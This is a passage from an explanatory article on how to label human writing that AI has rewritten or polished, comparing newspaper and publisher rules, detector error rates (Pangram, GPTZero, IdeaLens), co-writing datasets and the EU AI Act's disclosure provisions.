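| Hausmann, *Financial Times* | Condensing a longer draft | Above 70% | No AI in the writing process |
| Stankova, *San Francisco Standard* | Editing | About 33% | AI may assist if humans stand behind the article |

The column with the highest score broke no rule, but Hausmann's column, which scored lower, did. If the writers had swapped newspapers, Hausmann's editing would have been acceptable at the *Journal*, while Druckenmiller's and Stankova's would have broken the *Financial Times*'s rule. Saunders points out that the public criticised both Hausmann and Stankova, regardless of their newspapers' rules.

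Only Hausmann and Stankova clearly describe a model working on an existing human draft. Druckenmiller may have had a draft too, or he may have given the model an opinion and edited what it produced. Both his account and a score of 100% are consistent with either possibility.

### The case for judging by the words

Wording is part of what a writer offers a reader. People often work out what they think while looking for the right words, so a writer who leaves the wording to a model may skip some of the thinking. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that using AI raises questions about how much time and thought went into a piece.

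Gigot accepts a version of this argument for the *Journal*'s opinion staff. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reports that staff may not let AI draft a column, because readers need to know that the writers are not "subcontracting our ideas or prose". Gigot adds that younger writers need to learn to write for themselves.

Researchers also have a practical reason to count rewrites as machine text. If they put model rewrites in the human half of a dataset, a detector trained on it will learn to classify a model's habitual phrases as human. The rewrites may describe real experiences, but they are bad examples of how people choose words.

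The usual objection is that public figures have long put their names on other people's prose. Nover quotes the podcast host Joe Weisenthal as saying that nobody much minded when "some underling" wrote an entire opinion piece. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a byline guarantees who chose the words, but it helps a student less, because the teacher may be marking the wording itself.

### The case for judging by the ideas

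Pangram compares a model's rewrite of human text to one person paraphrasing another without citation, a classic case of plagiarism. This comparison supports counting the rewritten text as human. Paraphrasing without credit is wrong because the ideas still belong to the original author, even if every word has changed. By the same reasoning, an essay still belongs to its author after a model rewords it.

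This view also protects people who write in a second language. Karr and colleagues note that such writers may use AI for translation or clarity while keeping intellectual ownership of their work. Judging their work by wording alone would penalise them where they are already at a disadvantage.

It is hard to find out whose ideas they were. Gigot said that "nobody can doubt" the column was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion, and cited a long relationship with him. But someone can sincerely hold an opinion and still get the supporting arguments from a chatbot. An unknown student in the same position would also have no decades-long reputation to rely on.

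It may be impossible, even in principle, to tell from the final text alone whether it should count as human or machine. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes two hypothetical researchers who end up with the same wording. One had a model build the argument and accepted it without checking. The other developed and tested the argument in a long exchange with the model, then asked it to write up the result. Most people would give the second researcher far more credit for the same text.

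Disclosure would avoid part of the dispute, because an article can make the author's own argument and still carry a note that a chatbot worded it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Nover that the *Journal* should at least have included such a note. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Gigot doubts that disclosure would work, because editors might have to ask every contributor exactly how they had used a chatbot.

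### How much machine wording is too much?

A third option is to judge a text by how much of its wording came from a machine, so that an added comma is not treated the same as a complete rewrite. Detectors such as EditLens already give graded scores, but someone still has to choose the score at which a text counts as AI.

Whether rewritten text counts as human or machine can change the measured share of AI writing severalfold. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran Pangram on 310 guest columns from *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Ten reached the 80% needed for the label "AI", and another 40 were partly AI-generated. The share of AI writing was therefore 3% or 16%, depending on whether the partly AI-generated columns are counted.

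Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, argue that most detection research leaves such decisions unstated. They separate the history of a text, which is a matter of fact, from the label, which depends on three choices:

- **What use of AI is acceptable?** A rule might ban it entirely, or allow it as long as a person wrote most of the text.
- **What unit is judged?** If a person or a model wrote the whole text in one go, one label is enough. If they took turns, each sentence or passage needs its own.
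- **What kind of adversary is assumed?** A detector might have to deal with someone who replaces a few sentences of a machine-written essay to disguise it, or with nobody trying to disguise anything.

For whole documents, the first choice comes down to a number, which they call τ (tau). It is the minimum share of AI words that makes a document "AI":

AI share = words from the model / all words

In "The service was slow and the soup came cold", a model supplied two of the nine words, so the AI share is 22%. The sentence is machine text if the threshold τ is 20% and human text if it is 50%. Dycke and colleagues suggest that real policies would usually set τ between 10% and 50%.

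#### What real co-writing looked like

Dycke and colleagues built a text editor that recorded each change, so that they could trace where every word came from and apply different rules to the same texts. Ninety-nine people used it to write essays, explanations and scientific pieces of about 350 to 450 words. The researchers asked each person to write one text alone and three with a model, which could continue the text or revise a selected passage. The writer could accept or reject each suggestion.

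The resulting collection, AITDNA, has 362 texts. The researchers discarded another 90, mostly because the logs showed a long passage pasted in from elsewhere, which might have been unrecorded AI text. They then compared AITDNA with existing datasets:

| Dataset | How people or researchers made it | AI share | Switches between human and AI words, per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AITDNA | People wrote alone or with a model | 51% | 23 |
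| CoAuthor | People accepted short continuations from a model | 24% | 20 |
| BD | Researchers alternated human and machine passages | 66% | 3 |
| MixSet | Mostly models revising human texts | 65% | 32 |
| DetectRL, polished part | Models polished human texts | 64% | 50 |

Dycke and colleagues conclude that synthetic data does not match natural co-writing. In the polished datasets, a model reworks a complete human text in one step, so traces of both the human and the model appear throughout. The people in AITDNA went back and forth with the model, and how much they relied on it varied widely.

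The averages exaggerate the difference, though. People wrote about a quarter of the AITDNA texts alone, with no AI words and no switches. If the averages include those texts, as they appear to, the co-written ones have an AI share of about 69% and about 32 switches each, which is very close to MixSet. The measurement methods also differed, since the researchers had logs for AITDNA but had to reconstruct the edits in MixSet and BD by comparing versions. AITDNA is not entirely natural either, because its editor lacked the kind of chat window most people use.

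The finding about labels is more secure. MixSet and DetectRL label all these revised texts as AI, including some that contain no AI words. With τ at 50%, about a third of the revised texts would be labeled human.

#### What happens when a rule allows polishing?

Dycke and colleagues also tried counting a machine-worded sentence as acceptable if the writer asked only for language polishing, a rule closer to many real policies. They used a small GPT model to sort the requests, and its results agreed well with the judgments of two people who checked 70 sentences.

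Pangram had a false-positive rate of 34% on single sentences when every machine-worded sentence counted as AI. The rate rose to 60% when polished sentences counted as acceptable. Pangram's output was the same in both tests, but many flags that were correct under the first rule counted as errors under the second. GPTZero's rate rose from 18% to 54%.

Pangram's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.25, but that figure is harder to trust. ADAL, an open detector, flagged nearly every sentence and scored 0.57, which implies that about 40% of the sentences broke the rule. If Pangram caught most of the violations, its results imply a share nearer 10%, and the two shares can't both be right for the same set of sentences.

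### One set of flags, two error rates

The two readings of rewritten abstracts by Karr and colleagues, mentioned earlier, show the same problem in a simpler form.

| Abstracts and detector | Missed, if rewrites count as machine | False alarms, if rewrites count as human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2015, Pangram | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| 2013–2015, GPTZero | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025, Pangram | 19.9% | 80.1% |
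| 2023–2025, GPTZero | 51.5% | 48.5% |

The two figures in each row add up to 100%, so a detector can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. For example, lowering Pangram's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the share of rewrites it flags in the later period from 80% to 85%. This is an improvement if rewrites count as machine text, but it does more harm to honest writers if rewrites count as human.

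Which product looks better even depends on how the rewrites are counted. For the earlier period, the original abstracts, the rewrites and the new abstracts that Gemini wrote from the articles can be combined into one set. If rewrites count as machine text, Pangram classifies 87% of this set correctly and GPTZero 74%. If they count as human text, Pangram classifies 78% correctly and GPTZero 82%.

Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors "punish acceptable AI-assisted editing", which assumes that the rewritten abstracts should count as human. But they asked Gemini to rewrite each abstract and make at least some changes, not just to correct the grammar, and they acknowledge that whether such help is acceptable depends on local rules. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewrites, which is an error rate only if the rules allow this kind of help.

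### Can a detector tell whose ideas they are?

If the label depends on who came up with the ideas, a detector that analyzes wording is the wrong tool. *IdeaLens* introduces a detector that tries to identify the origin of the content instead. The paper defines content as what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order.

A language model first reduces a document to an outline, which keeps the content but loses most of the wording. For the ferry passage, the outline might be "Delay: ferry 40 minutes late on a Tuesday", followed by "Observation: eleven named boats, the favourite being *Second Mortgage*". The developers trained IdeaLens on outlines of web documents, taken from a collection of about a million documents that Pangram had labelled fully human or fully AI. A second model paraphrased the training outlines to remove any leftover human phrasing.

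In the main test, models wrote new documents from increasingly detailed plans based on existing documents. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the results when the models were given only the topic of a human document and had to supply nearly all the ideas, but 7% when they were given a full outline and had little to add. The rate fell most when the plans began to include content rather than just structure. When the plans came from AI documents, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so prompt length alone does not explain the drop.

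The contrast with Pangram 4, a newer version of the commercial detector, is large:

| Text | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a model from a full human outline | 6.8% | 92.4% |
| Human essays with minor corrections by a model | 0.5% | 54.6% |
| Human essays rewritten by a model | 2.6% | 94.3% |
| Stories people wrote from a model's outline | 68% | 8% |

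If the rewritten essays count as machine text because a model chose the words, Pangram 4 did very well on them and IdeaLens missed nearly all of them. If they count as human text because a person supplied the ideas, IdeaLens was right about nearly all of them and Pangram 4 was wrong about most.

#### Did it learn about ideas or about Pangram's labels?

IdeaLens's training labels are its weak point because they come from Pangram, which classifies documents by their wording. The developers had to assume that human wording meant human ideas and AI wording meant AI ideas. The documents behind the plans in the main test came from the same Pangram-labelled collection. The fall from 95% to 7% therefore shows that IdeaLens can recover Pangram's label for an original document from its content, even after a model has written a new version, but it is not independent evidence of who had the ideas. If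 Pangram wrongly labelled a certain kind of human web page as AI, IdeaLens could learn the same mistake, and this test would count it as correct.

The last three rows of the table are better evidence for this purpose, because the researchers knew where the texts came from without relying on Pangram. The essays are the strongest evidence, because IdeaLens almost never flagged them after a rewrite, even though it caught 91% of fully machine-made documents across 19 other tests.

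The story test is much smaller, with 50 stories that seventeen computer science students and academics wrote from outlines of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few stories, the true detection rate could be from 54% to 79%. The collection also has no stories that the same people planned themselves, which are needed to measure how often IdeaLens wrongly flags their own ideas. When the developers gave IdeaLens the full stories instead of outlines, it flagged only 6%, perhaps because the writers had added details of their own.

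IdeaLens can classify a text only by the kind of content it has. According to the developers' analysis, it treats checkable sources and admitted drawbacks as signs of a person, and claims that could apply to anything as signs of a model. That is a reasonable guess about typical documents, but IdeaLens could misclassify a person's vague plan as machine text and, as with REVEAL, invented details could get a model's text classified as human.

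The detector is also least stable for documents near its threshold. Because the outline varies slightly each time, the developers repeated the process five times for each document, and the verdict for documents near the threshold stayed the same only 52.5% of the time. The detector caught 51% to 79% of stories by four models newer than its training data, compared with 97% for older models.

The developers also ran IdeaLens on Druckenmiller's column, and it gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas came from AI, well above its threshold of 86.3%. This doesn't refute Gigot, and the developers say it is not direct evidence of how the column came about. A common argument about bond markets could look machine-made even if Druckenmiller had believed it for decades.

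Neither "human" nor "machine" is the correct label for many texts. If a person brings three points and a chatbot suggests two more, the ideas came from both. *IdeaLens* treats the middle levels of its test this way, reporting average scores for them instead of accuracy.

### What do the written rules require?

The rule a writer was working under is the best guide to whether they did something wrong. Writers can know in advance what they may do, and nobody has to settle what authorship means. But a label based on the rule doesn't describe the text, since the same article can be acceptable on one website and misconduct on another. A rule is also no help where nobody has agreed on one. Palmer (2026) reports in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?* that academia has no consensus on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins, and that this discourages many academics from disclosing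 their use of AI.

Some newspaper rules are strict enough to cover very light polishing. Albergotti reports that *The Washington Post* requires guest writers to confirm that AI or "editing software" did not create or manipulate their submission. Taken literally, that could rule out a spellchecker. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, told Albergotti that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar of an essay for the *Post*. Pangram labelled it 100% AI. The rule forbids the use Schnell described, whether or not "100% AI" is a fair description of the essay.

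Academic publishers tend to ask for disclosure instead. *IdeaLens* cites the policies of Springer Nature and the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 as rules that depend on who came up with the ideas. Earlier versions of the two policies differed on whether authors had to disclose polishing. In 2025, Springer Nature did not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", meaning improvements to the readability, style and grammar of human-written text. ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model, including help with wording.

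Suppose a writer finishes a draft and has a model reword all of it, keeping every fact and argument. The rules would treat the result like this:

| Rule | Is the rewrite acceptable? |
| --- | --- |
| *Wall Street Journal*, outside contributors | Yes |
| *Wall Street Journal*, opinion staff | Probably not, since the prose must be their own |
| *San Francisco Standard* | Yes, if humans stand behind it |
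| *Financial Times* | No |
| *Washington Post*, guest writers | No |
| *New York Times*, guest writers | Unclear, because the ban covers "developing and drafting" |
| Springer Nature, 2025 | Yes, but a full rewrite may go beyond copy editing and need declaring |
| ICLR 2026 | Yes, with disclosure |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way. It exempts systems that assist with "standard editing" and those that do not "substantially alter" the user's input "or the semantics thereof". In the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 2 August 2026, though an amendment in July 2026 changed some of the Act's deadlines.

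Correcting grammar clearly fits the exemption. A thorough rewrite is harder to place, because it changes much of the input but little of its meaning. The rewrite needs a mark if an exempt system has to leave both largely intact, but not if preserving the meaning is enough.

Under a separate duty in Article 50(4), anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper column would normally be exempt, even if a model had written all of it. The Next Web complains that under these rules an AI-written article can go unlabelled while a proofread email gets a marker. It is right about articles that an editor has reviewed, but its claim about emails is hard to reconcile with the exemption for standard editing, unless the proofreading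 tool also rewrites the email.
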